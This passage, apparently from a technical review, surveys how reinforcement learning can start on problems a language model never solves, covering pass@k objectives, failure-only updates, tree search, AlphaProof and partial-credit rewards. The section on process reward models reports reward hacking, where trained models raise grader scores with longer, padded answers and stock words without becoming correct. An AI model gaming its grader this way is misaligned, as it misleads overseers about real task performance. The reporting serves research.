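Some tokens gain much more probability than others. In reasoning models, these are often words such as "Wait" and "maybe", which signal a change of approach and can be followed by many different tokens. The model then writes these words more often, its rollouts become more random, and the next rare success has the same effect on a flatter distribution. POPE argues for this explanation in its appendix but doesn't test it separately, though it fits the measured rise in entropy. Both experiments used a single four-billion-parameter model.

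### Rewarding one success in k

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes p, but several researchers have proposed maximizing pass@k instead, so that the model earns full credit if any of k attempts succeeds. Training then pushes the model less towards a single approach, and the researchers hope that one of its more varied attempts will be correct.

Differentiating pass@k shows how far that hope can go. Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chain rule gives

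∇ pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

The new objective therefore multiplies each problem's ordinary gradient by a number that depends only on p and k. At k = 8, the multiplier is 7.9 for a problem with p = 0.001 and 0.06 for one with p = 0.5, so hard problems count for much more relative to easier ones. But ∇p equals p times ∇ log p, so when p is zero, the gradient is still zero after any finite multiplication.

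| Success rate p | Multiple of ∇ log p, ordinary objective | Multiple of ∇ log p, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.075 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0079 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every training problem is hard, even the reweighting disappears, because all the multipliers are close to k. The Adam optimizer then largely cancels this shared factor in the gradients.

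The trainer has to estimate this gradient from a group of n rollouts. Qu and colleagues used a formula by Walder and Karkhanis that gives each correct rollout a reward of k/n. Each wrong rollout gets k/n multiplied by the probability that k − 1 rollouts, drawn at random from the other n − 1, include a correct one. Wrong rollouts can earn a reward because a set of k rollouts counts as a success if any of them is correct. If all n rollouts are wrong, that probability is zero, so every reward is zero and there is no update.

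When one of eight rollouts is correct, each wrong answer receives (k − 1)/7 of the correct answer's reward. This fraction is 0 at k = 1 and 43% at k = 4. At k = 8, all eight rollouts receive the same reward, so subtracting the group's average leaves zero for each. Qu and colleagues argue that this shrinking gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers slows learning on hard problems, where correct rollouts are scarce.

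Their experiment on the hard set is consistent with this. Raising k above 1, the value that gives the ordinary objective, lowered both the average reward and the share of problems with at least one success in eight attempts. The drop in average reward is to be expected, since the new objective no longer optimizes for single attempts. But the share of problems with a success in eight attempts is close to the quantity the new objective was supposed to increase.

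Prakash and Buvanesh tested a related method by Chow and colleagues, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, on their star-graph task. This method also rewards the model for getting at least one answer right in N attempts, but it keeps non-zero weights on wrong answers when every attempt fails. The success rate stayed at zero on the ten-by-ten graphs. The method also failed on the five-by-five graphs, which plain training can learn.

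Prakash and Buvanesh trace the failure to the size of those weights. When the chance of failure is close to 1, the weights on wrong answers become very large, and training sharply lowers the probability of the sampled answers. The responses quickly grew longer and degenerated into repeated characters. Clipping the weights did not lead to a solution. Starting with a strong KL penalty of 0.1 and lowering it to 0.001 during the run prevented the collapse, but the success rate stayed at zero.

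The same method worked on three-by-three graphs, which the base model could already solve some of the time. That makes a simple programming error less likely, though Prakash and Buvanesh wrote their own version because no official code was available. They say only that they believe large negative gradients caused the failure, and the degenerate outputs are consistent with that explanation.

### Training on failures alone

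Pushing down wrong answers can sometimes help. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight rollouts per problem. In one run, they allowed updates only from problems on which all eight rollouts had failed. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1, with no subtraction of the group's average, so every update pushed sampled wrong answers down. The model's pass@256 on two difficult benchmarks still rose above the base model's. When they instead restricted updates to problems with more successes, pass@256 tended to fall, and it fell further at higher success rates.

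This seems to clash with the earlier proof that the expected update is zero when every answer gets −1. That proof requires p to be exactly zero, so that the sum runs over all possible answers. If some correct answers exist, the sum over wrong answers alone is

−Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = −∇(1 − p) = ∇p

Punishing only the wrong answers moves the parameters, on average, in the direction that raises p, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and any probability the wrong answers lose goes to the correct ones.

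The calculation extends to Chen and colleagues' run, where a group counts only if all G of its rollouts fail. For any one rollout, the other G − 1 all fail with probability (1 − p)^(G−1). Summing over the G rollouts gives an expected update of G(1 − p)^(G−1) ∇p, which is exactly the gradient of pass@G. Training on all-wrong groups of eight is therefore, on average, training for pass@8, which makes a gain in pass@256 less surprising.

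Individual groups' updates vary widely around this average. At p = 0.001, the useful part of one group's update is 0.0079 times ∇ log p, while each of the eight samples adds a full-sized push away from whatever the model wrote. This noise cancels only over many groups. Chen and colleagues' batches contained 1,024 problems before filtering, and all the problems update the same parameters, so small consistent effects could add up.

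A theorem by Liu and colleagues describes the same process for single tokens. When the trainer pushes down incorrect tokens, the probability it frees goes to the correct ones in proportion to how much they already have. Suppose one wrong token has 90% of the probability and the correct token has 0.1%. Removing the wrong token and sharing its probability proportionally among the rest would raise the correct one to 1%. If the correct token started at zero, it would stay at zero. The theorem also contains a term for tokens that no rollout sampled. This term can help or hurt, and it shrinks as the group of rollouts grows.

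What we can learn about hopeless problems from the experiment depends on the training data. Chen and colleagues calculate how often the model would fail all eight training rollouts on a problem it could solve within 256 attempts.

| Chance of a success in 256 attempts | Chance that eight training rollouts all fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97.9% |
| 90% | 93.1% |
| 99% | 86.6% |
| 99.9% | 80.6% |

If the model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, but all eight rollouts in a training group will fail 66% of the time. With 32 rollouts, that falls to 19%, so larger groups would better separate problems the model rarely solves from those it never solves. The gain in pass@256 could have come entirely from problems the model already solved occasionally. The two benchmarks were also separate from the training set, so the result measures transfer to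 new problems and doesn't show whether the failed training problems became solvable.

Chen and colleagues turned the finding into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating. It weights each problem by how much a small rise in p would add to pass@k, which is the multiplier k(1 − p)^(k−1). Since p is unknown, the method starts with all values equally likely, updates their probabilities using the number of successes in eight rollouts, and averages the multiplier over the updated distribution. At k = 16, a problem with no successes gets a weight of 6.0. One success lowers the weight to 2.1, two to 0.66 and three to 0.19, and the method drops problems with four or more from training. For problems with some successes, it still reinforces the correct rollouts, at 0.3 of their normal strength.

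The table compares pass@256 for this method, the base model and REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm.

| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | Bayesian Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

On the first three benchmarks, the method mainly prevents a loss that ordinary training causes. Stopping a related training method after five of its twenty epochs prevents much of the same loss, with scores of 77.4% on OlympiadBench and 79.4% on MinervaMath. On AIME 2025, the method clearly improves on the base model, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain amounts to three more solved. Each figure comes from a single training run. The method is also less accurate than GRPO on single attempts, scoring 37.1% on OlympiadBench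 compared with GRPO's 39.6%.

Zhang and colleagues use failures more cautiously. When a problem still has no success after its extra rollouts, they compare each mark with their estimate of p instead of the group's average. The estimate is always above zero, so a mark of 0 gets a slightly negative advantage. As failures accumulate, the estimate shrinks and the advantage moves closer to zero, so a problem that looks hopeless doesn't produce the ever larger pushes seen in the best-of-N runs. The full method matched or slightly beat GRPO with about half the training compute, though most of the saving came from updating on fewer rollouts per problem.

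The evidence on failure-only updates is mixed. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports better results when the trainer drops this term for all-wrong groups. Chen and colleagues' base model, however, solved 64.5% of MATH-500 problems on the first attempt, so it probably had some chance of solving most of its training problems. On the star graphs, correct answers had little or no probability for the updates to increase.

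### Rewarding new ideas

A model can vary its wording while repeating the same mistaken approach, so Tuyls and colleagues measure novelty in the model's internal representations instead of its tokens. At each position, a language model computes a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers from which it derives the probabilities of the next token. The researchers average the final-layer hidden states over a whole response and compress the result to 512 numbers. The resulting vector h should reflect the response's content more than its wording.

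The novelty bonus for a response is

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of h hᵀ over the group

I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive constant that keeps Σ invertible. The matrix Σ records how much the group's vectors cover each direction, and dividing by it makes the bonus small in directions that many vectors share and large in directions that few do. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and λ = 1, and that seven responses have the vector (1, 0) and the eighth has (0, 1). Then Σ has 8 and 2 on its diagonal, so the seven similar responses each get a bonus of 1/8 and the unusual one gets 1/2. The trainer multiplies the bonus by a constant β and adds it to the verifier's mark.

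This does give an all-wrong group a non-zero update, which is more directed than an entropy bonus because it moves the model away from the approach it keeps repeating and towards the one it tried once. In the example, if the trainer also divides by the standard deviation, β cancels out and the unusual failure has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer in a group of eight. The update then pushes the model strongly towards a wrong answer, and the formula doesn't distinguish a new line of reasoning from unusual nonsense.

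Tuyls and colleagues first tried the measure without any training. They drew a large pool of responses and picked a small, varied subset for the verifier to check. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved verifier efficiency by more than 50% on four sets of mathematics and programming tasks. The method reduces how many responses the verifier checks, but the model still has to write the whole pool first. It also can't find a correct answer if the pool doesn't contain one.

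Training with the bonus improved success rates when the model was allowed many attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the bonus needed 80 attempts to match the success rate that the GRPO-trained model reached in 256. Across the three benchmarks tested, GRPO needed 3.2 to 13.4 times as many attempts to reach the same success rate. Trained models usually fall below the base model when both are given many attempts, and the bonus removed this drop. On AIME 2024, however, a rival method that rewards unlikely correct answers did slightly better up to about 64 attempts.

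Tuyls and colleagues cite the near-absence of correct answers as a reason to explore. Their benchmark comparisons are a weaker test than POPE's hard set of whether exploration finds a first success, because pass@256 on a whole benchmark can rise when the model improves on problems that the base model already solved once in a few hundred attempts.

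## Does tree search find answers that separate attempts miss?

When a rollout goes wrong at the last step, ordinary training discards the correct steps before it and starts the next attempt from the beginning. Tree search keeps partial solutions and continues from them. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero used it to reach superhuman strength at chess and Go, and several research groups have built it into language model training.

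The root of the tree is the problem, each node below it is a partial solution, and each *leaf* is a finished answer that the verifier can mark. The best-known version, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four operations. The program selects a promising node, and the model writes several alternative next steps from it. The program then estimates how good each new partial solution is, either by having the model finish it and marking the result or by using a trained network. Finally, it passes the estimate back up the path to the root to guide the next selection.

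The classical selection rule, UCT, picks the child node with the largest value of

Q + λ √(ln N_parent / N)

Here Q is the average result of the attempts that passed through the child, N is the number of those attempts, and N_parent is the number that passed through its parent. The first term favours branches that have done well, the second favours branches that have rarely been tried, and λ sets the balance between them. If every leaf so far has failed, Q is the same for all children, so the rule picks the child with the fewest attempts.

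### How much an evaluator is worth

In the ten-step problem, each step has a 0.3 chance of being right, so separate attempts need about 169,000 rollouts, or 1.7 million steps, for one success. A checker could instead examine each step as the model writes it, so that the model rewrites a rejected step rather than starting again. If the checker is never wrong, each step takes about 3.3 tries on average, and the whole solution takes about 33. The table also covers less reliable checkers, which sometimes accept a wrong step and so let the model finish a wrong answer.

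| What the program knows about a partial solution | Average number of steps written per correct answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (separate attempts) | 1,700,000 |
| A checker accepts half of all wrong steps | 35,000 |
| A perfect check after step five, then one at the end | 4,100 |
| A checker accepts one wrong step in ten | 220 |
| A checker accepts no wrong steps | 33 |

Branching without such information does not make a leaf more likely to be correct. Each leaf still requires ten correct steps, each with a 0.3 chance, so a thousand leaves contain the same average number of correct answers whatever the shape of the tree. Sharing early steps reduces the number of steps generated per leaf, but it also makes leaves more likely to fail together. If the model writes four continuations at every step, the complete tree has about a million leaves and 1.4 million steps. It contains 6.2 correct leaves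 on average, but 57% of such trees contain none, because the correct leaves are concentrated in trees with more correct early steps. Separate attempts with the same total number of steps would find at least one correct answer 56% of the time, compared with 43% for the tree.

At first, the evaluator can't get its information from the leaves either. A common estimate of a partial solution's value is the share of its continuations that end correctly. In the ten-step problem, the model writes a correct first half once in 412 tries, and a correct first half leads to a correct answer once in 412 continuations. Multiplying the two gives 169,000 again, so the first estimate above zero takes as many attempts as the first success did without a tree. Search can reach a first success sooner only if the program can judge partial solutions in some other way.

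An earlier method, *Go-Explore* (2019), used novelty for this purpose. It was designed for tasks with sparse or misleading rewards, and it centered on returning to promising intermediate states. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020), the program keeps a pool of compressed descriptions of the states it has reached. It picks a state, retraces the route to it and explores from there, adding any unfamiliar state to the pool. Once it has a solution, a second phase trains a policy to imitate that solution. Returning to an earlier state is even easier with a language model, since the software only has to supply the saved text, but an unfamiliar paragraph is much weaker evidence of progress than an unfamiliar room in a video game.

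### More leaves for the same tokens

Many tree methods for language models have no separate evaluator and help mainly because each leaf takes less compute to generate. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a continuation branching off at a random point takes about half as much compute as a full rollout. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports about 1.5 times as many samples for the same budget. A saving of this size would still be far too small to solve the ten-step problem.

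*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) chooses its branching points more carefully. In its training set-up, the model first writes six complete answers. The software finds the two tokens in each answer where the model was least certain, excluding those near the end, and the model writes two new endings from each of those points. This produces 30 answers with about as much computation as 16 to 18 separate ones. The paper tests the sampling method on 500 olympiad-level problems with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

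| Sampling method | Answers per problem | Tokens per problem | Problems with at least one correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 16 | 19,858 | 52.4% |
| Tree, random branching points | 30 | 24,213 | 54.8% |
| Tree, uncertain branching points | 30 | 22,268 | 56.9% |
| Separate attempts | 64 | 79,367 | 67.4% |
| Tree, random branching points | 136 | 89,452 | 70.0% |
| Tree, uncertain branching points | 136 | 77,768 | 71.0% |

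The trees with random branching points used more tokens than the separate attempts. Quadrupling the token budget for separate attempts added 15 points, and at that rate the extra tokens account for about 2 of the smaller random tree's 2.4-point lead. After the same adjustment for extra tokens, trees that branch at uncertain tokens still lead by three to four points. The model's uncertainty can be measured before it has sampled a correct answer, but it only shows where the alternatives diverge, not which one is right. Classical Monte Carlo tree search did worse than separate attempts that used the same amount of computation.

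For training, Hou and colleagues set the value V of each node to the fraction of the leaves below it that are correct. A step's advantage is its value minus the root's, plus its value minus its parent's, with the sum scaled down for steps that many leaves share. If no leaf is correct, every V and every advantage is zero, so the model learns no more from the tree than from a group of separate attempts that are all wrong.

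After training with tree search, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 44.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 41.6% after training on separate attempts. Both methods used about the same number of tokens to generate answers, but the tree run trained on 30 answers per problem, nearly twice as many. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of those 30, the average fell to 41.3%, slightly below the result for separate attempts. They report that sampling with the tree takes about twice as long because current software is not built for it. They give no separate results for problems that had no correct answer at the start.

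In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) propose DATPO, which starts with a few separate rollouts of each problem and then sets the number of branching points, and of branches at each, in proportion to the share that failed. A problem whose rollouts all failed therefore gets the largest tree. They also found that the most uncertain tokens tend to cluster in a few short passages, so branching at those tokens keeps rewriting the same part of the solution. Branching at the start of the most uncertain sentences spreads the search out. Under a fixed budget, this found a correct answer for 17.3% of problems, compared with 12.0% when branching at uncertain tokens and 10.0% at random points.

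More branches on a failed problem raise the chance of a first success, but DATPO cannot learn from the problem if every branch fails. Its advantages are also differences between shares of correct leaves, so they are all zero when no leaf is correct. DATPO adds a bonus for branches that differ in content from their siblings, but only where the advantage is positive, because Yu and colleagues did not want to encourage wrong answers. After training, DATPO's average pass@k, with k at 8 or 64 depending on the benchmark, was 54.9% for Qwen2.5-3B-Base and 60.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 48.2% and 58.3% for GRPO. TreeRL scored below GRPO on both models, at 46.1% and 56.7%, so tree search does not reliably widen the range of problems a model can solve. These figures, too, are averages over whole benchmarks.

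### Searching the problems that failed

In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing search on unsolved problems. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained with 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They gave it four rollouts on each problem in a large mathematics collection and kept the 13,658 problems with a success rate below 25%, meaning all four rollouts failed. Four failures are a weak test, since p could still be as high as 53% by the 95% bound.

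DeepSearch runs Monte Carlo tree search on these problems. From each node the program selects, the model writes eight alternative passages of 256 tokens. The program chooses the next node by scoring all the unexpanded nodes in the tree, mostly on the value of each node's parent and slightly on the node's depth. Correct leaves count +1 and wrong ones −1, and the program passes these values back towards the root with decreasing weight. A node that has led to a correct answer keeps its positive value even if later attempts through it fail.

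If a round of search produces no correct leaf, the program picks the wrong answer in which the model was most confident and passes its score of −1 back up the tree. Until the first success, the values therefore record only where the model was confidently wrong. They can steer the search away from those branches, but they can't distinguish a nearly correct branch from a hopeless one. Picking the most confident wrong answer still seems to help, since the final model averaged 62.95% on six benchmarks with this rule and 62.09% when the program picked a wrong answer at random.

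DeepSearch trains on the answers that its search finds, and gives each passage an advantage equal to its value in the tree minus the average mark of the leaves. According to the published pseudocode, only trees with a correct leaf contribute. This restriction is sensible because in an all-wrong tree the average is −1 and the intermediate passages always have higher values, so training would reinforce them. DeepSearch also stores correct solutions to problems that the model still fails, and reuses them in later rounds alongside fresh rollouts.

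DeepSearch made a modest gain over ordinary training at similar compute. The starting model averaged 61.70%. Continued ordinary training raised this to 61.78% after 326 GPU-hours, while DeepSearch raised it to 62.95% after 330. Nearly six times as much ordinary training reached only 62.02%. The first version of DeepSearch scored 60.27%, below the starting model, so search alone did not guarantee an improvement. Wu and colleagues obtained the final result by changing how the program updates node values, computes advantages and selects nodes. None of their ablations replaces the search with separate attempts while keeping the filtered problems and stored solutions.

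The paper's appendix tracks the 13,658 hard problems. After one round, the search had solved 765 that the model still failed in all four attempts. At the start of the fifth round, there were 2,894 such problems, and another 5,829 had no solution from any source. The other 4,935 had left the hard set because the model had solved them at least once in four unaided attempts, though it probably solved some of them by chance.

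There is little evidence on zero-success problems, and this count is the closest these systems provide. It lacks the obvious control, a run that used the same number of tokens for separate attempts at the same problems. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, sixty separate attempts will produce at least one correct answer about 95% of the time, so they may well have found many of the solutions credited to the search.

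### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Formal mathematics gives more information about partial solutions. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a proof is a series of commands called tactics. Lean executes each tactic and returns the goals that remain, or rejects it as invalid. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs.

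Lean checks that a tactic is valid, but a valid tactic can still lead nowhere, so Lean falls short of the perfect step checker in the ten-step example. AlphaProof therefore has a network that proposes tactics and also predicts how many more a proof will need. Before reinforcement learning begins, the network trains on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. This gives the system an evaluator, learned from human proofs of other theorems, before its first success.

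Lean also confirms parts of a proof. When a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals, the search can prove each separately and keep the ones it has finished. If the ten-step problem divided into two independent halves, this would reduce the work from 1.7 million steps to the 4,100 in the table. The search prioritizes the subgoal that looks hardest, since all of them must be proved.

AlphaProof trains its network on the proofs its search finds. For each state in a proof, the network learns to predict the tactic used and the number of tactics remaining. It discards failed attempts, so a problem without a proof contributes nothing to training, much as in GRPO. However, AlphaProof randomly tries either to prove or to disprove each statement, and a disproof also counts as a success. It increases the search budget after failures, up to a cap, and eventually gives problems that stay unsolved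 a lower priority.

AlphaProof trained on about 80 million statements that a language model had translated into Lean from roughly a million problems. Hubert and colleagues found that the share it had neither proved nor disproved fell steadily during training. The network also became better at guiding the search. The final version solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with 300 search simulations. Earlier versions did not reach that level even with far more search. All these tests use search, so they don't show how often the network would write a full proof without it.

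If a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof continues training. A language model generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then runs its usual reinforcement learning on the variants and the original problem together until it proves the original or uses up its compute budget. The table gives the average compute per problem, in time on one TPU, Google's AI chip.

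| Method and compute per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The longest training run solved about 38 more of the 258 IMO problems than the 12-hour search did. Hubert and colleagues conclude that training on variants can solve problems that more search would not. But the two training budgets are 100 and 1,000 times as large as the 12-hour search. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours of search, each tenfold increase in compute added about four percentage points on both the IMO and Putnam problems. If that rate continued, search alone would solve about 52% of the IMO problems and 48% of the Putnam problems with the smaller training budget, and about 56% and 53% with the larger one.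 Gains from search may well flatten before then, but the published results include no search of that length.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems it attempted, each after two to three days of training on variants. One of the three was the competition's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof did not solve the two combinatorics problems.

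## Can credit for partly correct work start the learning?

AlphaProof benefits from a checker that confirms finished parts of a proof. Ordinary written solutions have no such checker, and under all-or-nothing marking, a program that passes nine of ten tests gets the same 0 as one that crashes. A trainer can still give partial credit by continuing a rollout from each intermediate step and counting how often the continuations succeed, by having another model grade the steps, or by counting the tests a program passes. Rewards can then differ within a group of wrong answers, which would give GRPO a difference to learn from. But the behaviour that earns partial credit may not lead to complete solutions.

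### Continuing from every step

The method in *VinePPO* (2024) estimates how much each step of a rollout helped. The trainer cuts the rollout into steps, and at the end of each one the current policy writes K new continuations. As in tree search, the share that end correctly is an estimate of V, the value of the partial solution. The advantage of step i is the change in value across that step:

A_i = V(after step i) − V(before step i)

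The trainer multiplies the update direction for the tokens in step i by that step's advantage, A_i. Suppose K is 3, and one of the three continuations succeeds from the problem alone, two succeed after the first step, and none succeed after the second. The first step then has an advantage of +1/3 and the second has −2/3. GRPO would give both steps the same advantage because it scores only the whole rollout.

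If no continuation succeeds from any point, every V is zero and so is every difference between them. The same policy that failed on the problem also writes the continuations. Even from a correct halfway point in the ten-step problem, at least one of three continuations succeeds only 0.7% of the time.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes having a different model, called the prover, write the continuations. The formula is otherwise the same, with μ standing for the prover:

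A_i^μ = V^μ(after step i) − V^μ(before step i)

The method, Progress Rewards, combines this step advantage with the usual reward for the whole rollout. A trained network predicts the values, and searching with its predictions was more than 8% more accurate than searching with a model that grades only final answers. The paper also finds that a weak prover can improve a stronger policy. However, a prover that never succeeds or that succeeds from every point is not useful, because V^μ is then 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere, and the step advantages are all zero.

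### Helpers that could already solve the task

Prakash and Buvanesh tested both methods on the ten-by-ten star graphs, the path-finding puzzle on which plain training never produced a reward. The extra continuations made each iteration about five times slower, so they trained about five times as long. They also tried more continuations per step for VinePPO. The success rate stayed at zero with both methods because neither the policy nor the prover, which was based on the untrained model, ever completed a path correctly. On three-by-three graphs, which the base model could sometimes solve, both methods worked, and VinePPO needed fewer iterations than plain training.

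They then gave Progress Rewards much better provers. One was trained on five-by-five graphs and solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten task, and the other was trained on both sizes and solved about 85%. These provers produced non-zero step advantages about 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, so the model now had something to learn from. It still solved none of the test graphs, and its responses often degenerated into characters or words repeated until the text limit.

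Prakash and Buvanesh conjecture that this happened because the helpers were not well aligned with the policy being trained, but they ran no experiment that varied alignment while holding the helper's strength fixed. The helpers may also have been too strong. The prover counts as successful if any of four continuations is correct. If a helper solves each graph 65% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of four succeeds 98.5% of the time. The value then starts so close to 1 that a good step can hardly raise it.

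The implementation may matter too. Prakash and Buvanesh wrote their own version of Progress Rewards, which estimated values from continuations instead of training a network to predict them. It worked on the small graphs, so a basic programming error is unlikely.

### Models that grade steps

A *process reward model* is a language model trained to score individual steps of reasoning. It can score a step even if no continuation succeeds, because it has learned from solutions to other problems. But its scores are only predictions, and the policy may learn to write text that scores well without being correct, which is called reward hacking. *PAPO* (2026) reports reward hacking when only the steps were rewarded. Rewarding only the final answer led to a different problem, as the zero-advantage share rose from about 40% to 69% during training on Qwen2.5-7B.

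VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, uses the grader only for all-wrong groups. If a group contains both correct and wrong rollouts, training proceeds as in GRPO. If all of them fail, the grader gives each step j of rollout i a grade r_ij, and the trainer adds up the grades from that step to the end:

c_ij = r_ij + r_i,j+1 + … + r_i,last

The step's advantage is c_ij minus the average of all such sums in the group, divided by their standard deviation. Adding up the later grades gives a step credit for what follows it, since a step that looks sensible by itself may not lead to any progress.

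Agrawal and colleagues compared several versions on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a seven-billion-parameter grader. The table averages their scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Verifier only (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6% |
| One grade per answer, always on | 10.0% |
| One grade per answer, all-wrong groups only | 26.7% |
| Step grades, always on | 21.7% |
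| Step grades, all-wrong groups only (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Restricting the grader to all-wrong groups makes the largest difference. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, VeriGate averaged 43.6% and GRPO 42.0%. The paper's headline improvements of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains, so solving three of thirty AIME problems instead of two counts as a 50% improvement.

When Agrawal and colleagues used VeriGate on their 2,969 hard MATH problems, the verifier's reward stayed close to zero, as it had with plain GRPO. The model still averaged 24.7% on the six benchmarks, compared with 14.9% for plain GRPO on the same problems. It evidently learned something from the grades that helped with other problems, but the grades did not lead to a first correct answer on most of the problems it trained on.

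A model can learn to get higher grades without solving many more problems. On the same hard problems, training with one grade per answer raised the grades quickly but hardly changed the verifier's reward. Wrong answers with high grades tended to be longer, with more steps and certain stock words. Agrawal and colleagues also scored the outputs with a second grader, Math-Shepherd. The model trained on one grade per answer scored 0.51 with the grader used in training but only 0.03 with Math-Shepherd, while the model trained with VeriGate scored 0.20 and 0.14. Their verifier rewards were almost identical, at 0.017 and 0.016, so VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score did not reflect more correct answers.

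The grader is also less reliable on hard problems, where VeriGate depends on it most. Its scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but it gave low scores to many correct solutions on the harder DAPO-Math problems.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every sum c_ij in a group doesn't change the advantages, which rules out one way of gaming the grades. The proof doesn't cover a writing style that raises every individual grade by the same amount b. Such a style raises each c_ij by b times the number of steps from j to the end, so early steps and long answers gain the most. A model could still benefit from padding its solutions with harmless steps.

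### An invented programming language

When the task is to write a program, the trainer can replace the all-or-nothing reward with the fraction of tests the program passes. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used this reward to teach a model a task it had never succeeded at.

The task uses a small programming language adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game, and was designed so that no model could have seen it before. A robot enters a factory carrying a tape of coloured squares, written as a string such as RBRR. The program is a network of nodes. A *puller* removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot to a node that depends on that colour. A *painter* adds a colour to the end. The prompt explains these rules and sets a goal, and the model must write a program that sends the right robots to the exit.

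The main experiment used 742 training problems and 100 test problems from a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the program must accept a tape if it contains a given string anywhere. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the problems in 128 attempts each.

One of the base model's failed programs was nearly correct. The task was to accept tapes containing BRRR, and the model correctly planned a chain of states to track how much of the string had appeared. But the program rejected the robot at the first colour out of place, so it accepted only tapes that begin with BRRR. This program passes every test in which the tape should be rejected, so it can earn substantial partial credit. The program written after training returns to an earlier state instead. If it has read BR and the next colour is B, it goes back to the state for a single B, because that B may start a new match.

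Plain GRPO with all-or-nothing reward made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but the gains levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Sun and colleagues then used this phase as a warm-up before switching to all-or-nothing reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly. The trained model solved the test problems almost perfectly.

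The warm-up only had to make successes frequent enough for ordinary training to find them. Each step used 16 rollouts on each of 48 problems, or 768 in total, so a success rate of 0.01% would produce one correct program about every 13 steps. If the base model failed 128 times on each of 100 problems, the 95% upper bound on its average success rate is 0.023%, so those failures do not prove that its rate was below 0.01%. The failure of plain GRPO is better evidence that the warm-up was necessary.

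Sun and colleagues call the jump *grokking*, a term for when networks generalize long after memorizing their training data. Here the training reward was near zero until the jump, so the resemblance is mainly in the curve's shape. Simple gradient ascent can produce a similar shape. A small step along ∇p raises p in proportion to the squared length of ∇p, which is p² times the squared length of ∇ log p. If the length of ∇ log p stays constant, going from 0.01% to 1% takes a hundred times as long as going from 1% to nearly 100%. Real optimizers alter these figures, but a sudden jump does not by itself prove that the model discovered the solution at that moment.

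### Replay, feedback and easier puzzles

Training for 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 GPUs, so Sun and colleagues tried to shorten the long wait by storing successful programs. When a problem came up again, they added as many as three recent successes to its group of rollouts. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level than it did without the stored programs. Sun and colleagues suggest that the stored programs slowed this phase because an older version of the model had written them.

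They then combined replay with feedback during the attempt. When the model finished a program, the software removed the marker that ends the response, inserted information such as the failed tests, and let the model continue. This also made the jump happen earlier, but training became less stable. In one common failure, the model kept its original wrong program after seeing the feedback. Replay and feedback sped up learning that the warm-up had already made possible.

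Easier puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only if they were the right kind. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model almost completely mastered HAS when the intermediate puzzles involved matching patterns, such as one or more repeats of BRB. Its success rate on HAS stayed low when they involved reading the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. Pattern matching uses the same kind of state tracking as HAS, while comparing numbers requires different reasoning.

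### How far the result extends

Sun and colleagues saw the same plateau and jump when they trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another family, on HAS. They also saw this pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the pattern-matching puzzles and on BouncingSim, where the model writes a program to predict the position of a ball bouncing inside a polygon. The base model already succeeded occasionally on both tasks, so they aren't further examples of learning that starts with no correct answers. On the pattern-matching puzzles, 100 steps of warm-up still made learning faster and steadier, but performance eventually collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered them.

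The BouncingSim experiment also measured transfer. The model trained on 6,000 basic problems with all-or-nothing reward and no warm-up.
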